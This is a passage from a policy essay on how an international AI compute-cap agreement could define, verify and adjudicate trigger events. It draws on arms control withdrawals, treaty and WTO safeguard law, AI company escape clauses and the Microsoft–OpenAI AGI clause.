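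The naval case also fits suspicion of a country outside the agreement much better than suspicion between parties. Japan was outside the treaty, so the three parties could settle among themselves what to believe, and no Japanese expert sat on a panel. A and B could do the same if they suspected a third country. But if A suspects B, B has to accept the evidence even though it has the most reason to reject it.

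### Inspections that reveal too much

A party that suspects a breakthrough will naturally want more inspection, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse it. For an arms control deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

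The main historical example is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing and largely presumed that they were, given Iraq's record of concealment. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

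The model behind the argument has a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, which B can lose if it is caught. G is what B gains from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is again the weight on the next period. B keeps to the deal if

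δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With δ = 0.9, S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, A must be able to detect at least 36 percent of unfinished efforts. Raising λ to 0.3 raises that minimum to 70 percent. Suppose that any inspection able to detect more than half of these efforts would also show A so much that A would do better to break the deal and exploit what it had learned. A deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. AI laboratories can move very fast, and the faster a state could achieve a breakthrough, the more access its rival needs.

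Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody knows at once when B succeeds. That is true of a nuclear test, but B could keep a new AI model secret and keep benefiting from the deal. With λ at 0.2, A would then need to detect 61 percent of efforts instead of 36, which is already over the ceiling in the example. The model also assumes no false alarms, which are common in evidence about AI.

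Coe and Vaynman argue that capital ships were the great success of interwar arms control because spies could check the limits without inspections. The *Yamato*, the largest battleship in the world, suggests that a determined government could still hide a ship's size. Spies could tell that Japan was building something large, but not how large. Even so, warships are easier to monitor than most things. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with cyber weapons, which aren't large physical objects and are hard to tell apart from civilian technology.

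A large data centre is hard to hide, like a shipyard, but an unreleased model is only a file inside it and is closer to a cyber weapon. To show what the model can do, B must let somebody run it, and a skilled evaluator will learn its strengths, its weaknesses and perhaps how to attack it. B's laboratory may also do secret work for its armed forces on the same machines. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated", and find that inspections threaten a closed state with military-run sites much more than an open one with civilian firms. The same inspection rights could therefore pose quite different risks to two states.

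Algorithmic advances are harder to verify. B could prove that it had found a more efficient training method by showing it to A, but then A would have the method too. B could avoid this by repeating the training run under inspection in its own data centre. But to prove that it hasn't found such a method, B would have to disclose every notebook and conversation in its laboratories.

A also has secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman mention a "disclosure dilemma", similar to ones studied by Carnegie and Carson, in which a state that reveals its evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect cheating later. If A announces that B finished a particular run in a particular week, B will look for whoever knew the date. The more specific the evidence A reveals, the more likely A is to lose its source.

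All this favours triggers based on AI's physical inputs. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence about Japan between 1920 and 1941, found that assessments of Japanese industry were highly accurate while those of technology and tactics were flawed. A would likely estimate B's chips and electricity more accurately than its algorithms. A clause could, for instance, let A demand answers when B's computing capacity passed an agreed level. A breakthrough that came from a better method on the same chips, as in the opening scenario, would not trigger it, and this kind of breakthrough is the hardest to prove.

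### Company rules that bend to rivals

AI companies have written their own clauses about rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

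A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop unilaterally when safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would delay development if it thought both that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

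The usual defence of an escape clause is that a careful company which stops alone leaves frontier development to less careful ones. Kaplan defended the February change roughly in these terms. Publishing the clause is also more honest than quietly dropping a strict promise under pressure, and it may make companies more willing to adopt strict rules. Rosendorff and Milner made that last argument about tariffs.

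Critics reply that such clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's last condition slows this decline in standards but doesn't stop it, because "more protective than the rival" may still be far below what OpenAI had considered necessary. The test of added risk is also weak when several companies apply it. If five developers each add a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, each can call its own share small, but together they create a chance of nearly 5 percent. The company that would benefit from a looser rule also decides whether the rival has crossed the threshold.

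I would put more weight on the critics' last point than on the others, since it is the one that drafting can fix.

OpenAI's wording at least ties the event to another developer's released system, which outsiders can test. Anthropic's 2024 wording also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. A company relying on that provision would have been sure of the danger but without enough proof, as Hull was in March 1938.

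## Does an event that was forecast still count as a surprise?

A party that can prove its rival has made a breakthrough may still be told that everyone expected it. International law often excuses a state from a promise only if the change in circumstances was unforeseen. This condition is awkward for AI because somebody has predicted nearly every possible outcome in print, so almost any change could be called foreseen. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI describes a Berkeley conference where many people took the arrival of human-level AI seriously, and contrasts them with sceptics who think AI is "practically useless".

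### The general rule for treaties

If an agreement has no suitable clause of its own, a state can fall back on Article 62 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The rule is also customary law, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, so it binds countries such as the United States that never ratified the convention. A party that wants to end or leave a treaty on this ground must show four things:

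- Circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty have changed fundamentally.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

A party can't rely on the article if its own breach caused the change, and no party can use it to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary.

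Two well-known claims failed. One arose in the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case (1973), which concerned a 1961 agreement between Britain and Iceland. Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. Iceland said it would keep working for a wider zone, but promised six months' notice of any extension and agreed that either country could take a dispute to the Court. Iceland gave notice in August 1971, and Britain went to the Court.

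Iceland stayed away from the hearings, but its government argued in public statements and letters that circumstances had changed. As the International Court of Justice understood the legal argument, states now generally recognised 12-mile zones, so Iceland had made a concession for something it would have got anyway. Iceland also argued that modern fleets could catch far more fish and threatened the stocks it lived on. The Court rejected the legal argument because Iceland had already received the benefit of the bargain. It left open whether the new fishing techniques were a fundamental change. They might matter when it judged the wider zone, but they did not change Iceland's duty to let the Court hear the dispute.

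The other claim came from Hungary, which had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in 1992, citing political change, the project's falling economic value, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment, the Court held that these changes, even taken together, would not radically transform what Hungary still had to do. It also found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had articles that allowed the parties to take account of it.

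State A would probably lose too. B's efficient new model has made the cap much less protective, but A still has the same obligation, to train nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a stronger case for invoking Article 62, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That would at least change what restraint means for them. But now that Finke has published the scenario, future negotiators will find it hard to claim they did not foresee it.

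Careful drafting can make this worse. Suppose the preamble says that both parties agreed to the cap because no model trained under it could match the old 10²⁷ models. This would help A prove that the assumption was essential to its consent, but it would also help B argue that the parties had considered that the assumption might fail. A treaty that names an event should therefore state the consequence and say that the clause applies whether or not anyone foresaw the event.

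### The hat case

Trade law has a similar test with a longer record. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a government suspend a tariff promise if "unforeseen developments" and the promise itself lead to a rise in imports that causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers.

The first dispute was about women's fur felt hats, on which the United States had cut its tariff in 1947. Fashion then shifted towards velours and other special finishes, imports rose, and the United States withdrew the cut. Czechoslovakia complained, and in 1951 a working party of GATT members defined unforeseen developments as those that arose after the negotiations and that the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. According to the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a change in hat styles did not meet this definition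 by itself, but the extent of its effect on competition did, and the United States won.

It can make sense to call a change foreseeable but its type and scope unforeseen. GATT's *Summary Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1951) shows that Czechoslovakia's delegate, Tauber, could not see how this applied to a change in hat styles. Anyone in the hat trade knows that fashions change, but a negotiator who expects a small shift may sensibly make a promise that a large one would ruin. The same is true of a negotiator who expects algorithms to improve by a factor of 3 a year when the true figure is 10.

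The United States had wanted an easier test. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation to the Sixth Session* held that developments were unforeseen if the negotiators had not in fact foreseen them, and that the United States' own word on this should be enough. The delegation could also fall back on a bolder argument, that no government would grant a concession if it expected serious injury, so any serious injury must be unforeseen. A could say the same about its cap, since it would never have agreed to a limit that it expected to become useless in two years. If other states accepted this argument, the requirement that developments be unforeseen would not exclude any claims.

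A test of what a party actually foresaw also rewards ignorance. If A's intelligence agency had predicted B's advance, A would lose its right to use the clause, while a government that never studied the question would keep it. B might also demand to see A's secret forecasts. The working party's standard of reasonable foresight avoids both problems, though somebody still has to decide what was reasonable.

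The working party gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt about the injury, but asked it to keep the measure under review and restore the tariff cut when it could. The WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX* records that the measure ended only with a renegotiation in June 1956, after more than five years.

### Proving that nobody could have expected it

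Governments mostly ignored the condition after that, and the WTO's 1994 Agreement on Safeguards did not mention it. Korea and Argentina, defending restrictions on dairy and footwear imports respectively, argued that the condition no longer applied. In December 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in both cases that a government must demonstrate unforeseen developments "as a matter of fact", but it did not decide whether either country had done so.

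In *US – Lamb* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government must show, before it acts and in its investigators' published report, that the developments it relies on were unforeseen. American investigators had noticed that lamb imports were shifting from frozen to fresh meat and that the cuts were getting larger, but had not explained why either change was unforeseen. They had finished their report seven months before the 1999 rulings, so they could not have taken those rulings into account.

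Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, reviewed all 14 WTO safeguard disputes decided up to 2022.

| Result | Disputes |
|---|---|
| No finding on unforeseen developments | 3 |
| Government failed to show that a development was unforeseen | 7 |
| Government showed this, but not that it caused the rise in imports | 3 |
| Government passed the whole test | 1 |

Critics consider the rule unworkable. *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* calls the requirements for safeguards "largely incoherent" and expects almost any government to lose if challenged. Zhou and Fang reply that most governments lost because they skipped the question or answered it in a few lines. They are right about seven of the losses, but the other three suggest that even a government that tries will find it hard to prove the link between a development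 and its effects.

The panels have usually interpreted "unforeseen" broadly. Governments have cited financial crises, wars, sanctions and a boom in fast-food restaurants, according to a list from IIFT, an Indian trade institute. In a 2022 dispute over European steel tariffs, the panel accepted that negotiators in the early 1990s knew about overcapacity in the industry but could not have foreseen its later scale. It also said that a new stage in an evolving situation can qualify. That reading would suit AI, where surprises are usually larger or earlier versions of something people expected.

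The one complete success, over American restrictions on solar panels, shows how such disputes can become arguments about historical records. The United States said that when China joined the WTO in 2001, it had not foreseen China's support for its solar industry. Zhou and Fang point out that a Chinese five-year plan had backed the energy sector as early as 1986, and that one programme put about 10 billion yuan into solar power. They think the panel should have demanded much more explanation.

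The WTO's requirement to identify a cause would be a serious obstacle in AI agreements. In a dispute over Argentina's restrictions on imported preserved peaches, the panel held that an unforeseen rise in imports was not enough to justify the restrictions. Argentina also had to identify the unforeseen development that caused the rise. Experts still disagree about why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, so a party that had to prove the cause might still be waiting for its review.

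### A trigger that ignores foresight

Under a safeguard in the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, a government may add a temporary duty on certain products when import volumes or prices cross a set threshold. The government need not show that anything was unforeseen or that its farmers have suffered.

For a product whose imports supply 20 percent of domestic consumption, the volume threshold is 110 percent of average imports over the previous three years, adjusted for any change in consumption. The extra duty on imports above that threshold can be at most a third of the normal duty and lapses at the end of the year. The price threshold is usually the average import price from 1986 to 1988, and the maximum extra duty rises as the price falls further below it.

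A customs office can apply these rules with a spreadsheet, but changes that everyone expected can also trigger them. If consumption is flat and imports grow by a steady 6 percent a year, each year's imports will be about 12 percent above the average of the previous three years, which exceeds the threshold. The price rule has a different defect. It compares today's prices with those of the 1980s without adjusting for inflation.

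If an AI agreement copied the volume rule, its trigger would be met constantly, because algorithmic efficiency improves by far more than 6 percent in an ordinary year. A trigger based on a fixed reference point, like the old prices, would eventually be met even if progress were slow. A and B would do better to measure how far progress departs from what they expected, which requires a forecast.

### How good are AI forecasts?

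In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most people had expected too little. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

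Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, was far too cautious about FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but Todd estimated that it was already $100 billion in July. Their forecast was only moderately too low, but revenue reached that level at least five months earlier than they expected.

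In both cases the forecasters got the direction right. A strict reading of "not foreseen" would therefore exclude these events, while the reasoning in the hat case would probably include the FrontierMath result. But the record covers a short period, and forecasters who have just been too cautious may overcorrect, so a treaty signed in 2027 could easily rest on forecasts that are too high.

### Three ways to write the clause

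No tribunal has applied these tests to an AI agreement, so this comparison does not rest on precedent. In the opening scenario, B's laboratory needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match models that had required 10²⁷ FLOP two years earlier. Whether this was a surprise depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress the negotiators believed.

| Yearly gain expected at signature | Compute expected after two years | B's laboratory needed |
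|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 times less |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 times less |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times more |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 5 times more |

Under a clause about "unforeseen developments", A would cite the first two rows and B the last two, and each would have support from respectable researchers.

A clause that names the event would start a review when any model trained under the cap matches the old 10²⁷ models. B's model meets that condition, so nobody has to discuss what the negotiators expected. But such a clause covers only the events its drafters thought of. A model that gained a dangerous new ability without matching the old models overall would not trigger it.

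The remaining option is to record a forecast at signature and specify how large a deviation from it triggers a review. For instance, the parties could record a yearly gain of 3× and start a review if anyone needs less than half the compute this implies. After two years the threshold would be 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and B's model would fall just below it. A would have to prove how much compute B used and how good the model is, but not what anyone foresaw or why progress sped up.

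The parties will then argue about the forecast instead, but they will do so before they sign, when neither knows exactly how it will turn out. A state that hopes to use the clause will want a low forecast, and its rival will want a high one. They could use the median of a panel of outside forecasters, but Todd's results suggest that a panel of superforecasters and a panel of executives would have produced very different triggers. They should also record a new forecast whenever they change the cap, or later disputes will depend on what people believed many years earlier.

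An honest forecast may also be too uncertain to help. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for the yearly gain runs from 2× to 50×. Over two years, those rates would compound to 4× and 2,500×, and almost nothing would fall outside that range. The parties would have to choose a narrower band and accept more false alarms.

A deviation clause also measures surprise rather than danger. If A and B had recorded a forecast of 10× a year, B's model would have arrived later than forecast and would not have triggered the clause, even though it did exactly what they had set the cap to prevent. The agreement therefore also needs the named event as a trigger, and either trigger should be enough to start a review. "Unforeseen developments" could stay as a catch-all for abilities that nobody thought to list, provided that the clause is based on what was reasonable to expect, covers size and timing as well as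 direction, and leads only to a review.

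## Who should decide that the event has happened?

Someone has to decide whether a trigger event has happened, however carefully the trigger is worded. A and B could leave that decision to whichever of them wants to use the clause, make it jointly, or give it to a technical body, an independent panel or a court. For withdrawal, the most drastic step, arms control treaties have nearly always let the withdrawing party decide for itself.

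### "Extraordinary events"

The usual wording of a withdrawal clause dates from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". American negotiators had wanted a right to leave if a state outside the treaty tested a weapon, and China was close to doing so. Soviet negotiators held that a sovereign state could leave anyway. The compromise named no specific event, and later treaties copied it with small changes.

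| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Must the notice state the events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | The other parties | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 months | The other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | The other parties, the convention's Executive Council, its depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
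| New START, 2010 | 3 months | The other party | Yes |

The words "if it decides" make the clause self-judging. Over the years drafters added people to notify and a duty to give reasons, but they gave nobody the power to reject those reasons. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created a permanent organisation with its own inspectors, gives that organisation no say over a withdrawal.

### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

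The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union would each stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said that the treaty was hindering the government's efforts to build defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

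The U.S. Department of State's *Text of Diplomatic Notes Sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the Ukraine* (2001) shows that the formal notice cited the clause by number. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, its "extraordinary events" were that some countries and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that some had recently shown they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. This was more a trend that had built up over years than an event. The recent demonstration was presumably the September 11 attacks, and perhaps the anthrax letters that followed, neither of which involved a missile.

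Russia did not contest the claim. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to leave, but called the decision a mistake. He said that it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defences. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed the statement and repeated that the decision posed no threat. The treaty ended six months later.

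Russia had prepared a reply, though. When its parliament approved START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads, in April 2000, the ratification bill listed the extraordinary events that would justify leaving it. These included an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). Russia declared itself free of START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended. Russia gave up little, because START II had never come into force, but the technique is useful. If A published such a list when it ratified an AI agreement, B would know what would make A leave, and the two would not have to agree on the list.

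At the end of 2001, Russia and the United States still disagreed about whether to put their next nuclear cuts in a treaty, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. In May 2002 they signed one that allowed either side to leave on three months' notice without citing an event as the reason. Eight years later, they returned to the older withdrawal wording in New START.

### North Korea's two withdrawals from the NPT

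In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its account of how much it had produced. The United States then showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste. On 25 February 1993 the board demanded access to both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

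North Korea named two extraordinary events: a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the agency's demand, which it said was based on American intelligence and was not impartial. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. Neither response had any legal effect on the notice, but American diplomats used the three-month notice period for talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

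On 10 January 2003, after a new dispute over uranium enrichment, North Korea revived the old notice. It blamed American hostility and the IAEA, and argued that its withdrawal would take effect the next day because only one day of the notice period had been left when it suspended the notice in 1993. Many governments thought it needed to give fresh notice, and the NPT does not mention suspending a notice. The parties never settled whether North Korea was still a member. At their next meeting, the chairman held its nameplate so that nobody had to rule on the question. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal until October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test.

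Nobody could overrule either government. The reactions differed mainly because Putin thought Russia could tolerate American missile defences, while North Korea's neighbours had good reason to fear its bomb. The reactions seem to have depended much less on how well the stated events fitted the clause.

### Why states accept such a vague clause

A government that will not let foreigners judge whether its survival is at stake may still join a treaty if it can leave on its own judgment. The 1963 wording let two rivals sign without agreeing on which dangers they had in mind. It also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, and lets a state withdraw without revealing its intelligence sources. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it said that a Russian missile broke the range limit, which Russia denied. The United States had made the accusation in 2014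 but did not publicly name the missile until 2017. A tribunal would have wanted more evidence, and earlier. A strict clause might also fail to stop a state determined to leave, and that state would then breach the treaty without notice instead of giving notice and withdrawing lawfully.

The objection is that if the other parties can't reject a state's reason for leaving, they can't tell whether the state is frightened or opportunistic. North Korea gave notice just after inspectors had caught it cheating, so the clause became a way to avoid the consequences. A state that had prepared a large training run before giving notice could use such a clause in the same way.

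On balance, a self-judging clause suits withdrawal fairly well, because a state gives up a lot by leaving. It suits escape much less, because the escaping state keeps the agreement's other benefits. New START had no escape clause, but in February 2023 Russia in effect created one by announcing that it was "suspending" its participation. It ended inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the limits on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. If A and B want to avoid improvised escapes like this, they need an escape clause under which someone other than the state seeking to escape decides whether the event has happened.

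### The parties, the experts or the judges

| Decider | How fast | Who can block a finding | Secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party itself | Days, plus any notice period | Nobody | Can stay secret |
| The parties together | Weeks to years | Any party under consensus, or a large enough minority in a vote | The accuser must persuade the others, perhaps including the accused |
| A technical body | Days to months | Whoever controls access to the site or model | The body can take a tip in confidence and look for its own proof |
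| A panel or court | Months to years | A party that rejects its authority or refuses to appoint members | Both sides normally see it |

With only two parties, a majority vote is the same as consensus, so B can veto any finding about itself. With more parties, much depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a surprise inspection of another member, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Nobody knows how well this would work under pressure, because no member has requested such an inspection in more than 25 years. An AI agreement could still copy the principle by starting a review unless most of the parties objected, while requiring most of them to approve a release from the cap.

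A technical body can act much faster if it already has staff and a right of access. AISI's Zero Energy runs typically took less than two days each. In North Korea, the IAEA did not have to take an accusation on trust, because its own samples had raised suspicion and it could use the American photographs to decide where to look. But it needed permission to enter the two sites, and its use of American intelligence gave North Korea an excuse to refuse. WHO's emergency committees avoid part of this problem because they only advise.

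Courts are slow. The dispute over the Danube dams reached the International Court of Justice in 1993, which ruled in 1997. An AI model would be several generations out of date after four years. Governments can also disable a court. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal. Courts also have difficulty with secret evidence. In the International Court of Justice's first case, over British warships that struck mines off Albania in 1946, Britain refused to produce its naval orders because they were secret, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. If A wanted a court to count B's silence as evidence, as Britain counted Japan's in 1938, the treaty would need a rule allowing it.

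A smaller panel can be quicker, but its accuracy depends on who appoints it. Suppose each neutral expert is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each state's appointee always votes for that state. A panel of three with a neutral chair is right 80 percent of the time, because the chair decides every case. A panel of five is right about 90 percent of the time if three members are neutral, and 94 percent if all five are. A and B should also choose the members before any dispute, when neither knows which of them will be the accuser.

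Drafters can also split the decision between a panel and the party invoking the clause. WTO rules let a government take measures that "it considers necessary" for its security in an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether there was an emergency, but it largely left the choice of measures to Russia. The United States rejected this reading and said the whole clause was self-judging. An AI agreement could make the split explicit by having a panel decide whether B's model had matched the reference model and letting A decide, within a set limit, how much to exceed the cap.

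### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

AI companies have already used several of these deciders in their agreements with one another. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would determine when the company had reached AGI, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported.

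This self-judging clause let the side that would gain from using it decide whether it applied. Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. No one settled what the definition meant in practice, either. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the questions of whether anyone could test it without putting a system to work in the real economy, and how to count a job whose economic value is unclear.

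As the models improved and Microsoft's investment grew to about $13 billion, the companies looked for a measurable test for AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report of these terms. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the old definition rather than a replacement.

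A profit figure protected Microsoft well. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed at a return of $92 billion, so the company would lose its rights only around the time it could expect to have its money. The figure was a poor indicator of general intelligence, because a brilliant system sold at a loss would fail the test and a popular but limited product might pass it. The word "able" also meant that the test still required judgment, because somebody would have to predict profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

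OpenAI could still make the decision alone, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, which Fortune (2025) describes as possible leverage for OpenAI. The dispute became public in 2025, when the companies were renegotiating their partnership, and each chief executive's view of AGI suited his own company. Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed claiming such a milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (Landymore, *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*) and preferred growth of 10 percent in the world economy as the test. Late that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed.

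In October 2025 the companies changed the decider. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) did not say who would choose the experts or how sure they had to be. The announcement also reduced what depended on the answer:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
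- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to host access to its models for other companies' software, would last until AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration, its models would have to stay under a compute threshold.

A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Reuters reported that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. For every $50 billion of annual revenue, a finding that the event had happened would therefore have saved OpenAI about $10 billion a year and cost Microsoft the same amount. Few AI experts have no ties to either company, and those few would have faced enormous pressure.

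The panel never ruled. On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not name the AGI clause, but Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder reported the same.

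OpenAI has not given up milestones altogether. Amazon's investment, announced on the day of the February statement, included $35 billion that Amazon must pay within five business days of a certain event. GeekWire found that the event's definition is blacked out in the public filing. Outsiders guessed that the event was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached".

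In seven years, the companies tried a vague definition, a financial one and a panel, then replaced the event with dates. OpenAI never used its power to declare AGI, probably because doing so would have meant a lawsuit against its largest backer, but the power gave it leverage in negotiations. The companies made each change while it was still unclear who would win a ruling, so both had something to gain from removing the risk. A side that was sure to win would have had little reason to give up the clause.

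Reuters points out that other industries have arrived at more concrete triggers. After a five-year lawsuit over a 2008 hurricane, investors in catastrophe bonds moved towards measures such as wind speed at a named place. Drug companies tie payments in mergers to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides on grounds unrelated to the merger. AI has no comparable measure, and the pandemic bonds show that even a concrete trigger can miss the event.

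States can copy only part of what Microsoft and OpenAI did. The companies could settle on dates because their dispute was about money, which they could divide in advance. A date does not protect A from a dangerous model that arrives before it. A and B can still reduce how much depends on any single finding, as the October 2025 terms did. For example, the treaty could let a panel release a state from the cap in small steps. It would also have to let A bring a case to the panel. Only OpenAI could start the process in the companies' agreement, which made sense when it was the side that wanted AGI declared, but B would not want to declare its own breakthrough.

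## Are scheduled reviews enough, or must events call them?

If an agreement schedules a review of the cap every January, nobody has to decide whether an event has happened. One party can ask for changes without proving that the other made a breakthrough, and the other can't block the meeting by denying it. The 1922 naval treaty also scheduled its conference on new technology by date.

Holding reviews on fixed dates also avoids implying an accusation. Naval officers in Tokyo took Britain's 1938 request for assurances as an affront, but a government can't easily take offence at a meeting that both sides agreed to years earlier. Scheduled reviews also help A protect its sources, because A can ask about a secret training run among a dozen routine questions.

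Scheduled reviews can come long after the events that justify them. In a three-year cycle, the average delay between an event at a random point and the next review is 18 months, and a laboratory that can choose when the event happens could stretch the delay to nearly three years.

### Planning to renegotiate

Scheduled talks can also help when nothing dramatic has happened. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled two states that don't know how an agreement will divide its gains and can find out only once it is in force. In the simplest version, they choose between a single two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with talks in between.

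According to a 2011 summary, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* assumes that states care about the future, dislike risk and are uncertain about the state of the world. It also assumes that writing a contract that covers every contingency is too costly, and that renegotiating and breaking an agreement are both costly. Finally, it assumes that states start with the same beliefs about what they don't know and revise them rationally as evidence comes in.

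Suppose the cap is worth 8 a year to states A and B together. One will get 7 and the other 1, but neither knows which it will be, so each expects 4 on average. To represent dislike of risk, let each state's satisfaction be the square root of its payoff. Average satisfaction is (√7 + √1) ÷ 2 = 1.82, the same as from a guaranteed payoff of about 3.3. Talks that restore an even split after the first period are therefore worth about 0.7 a year to each state when it signs.

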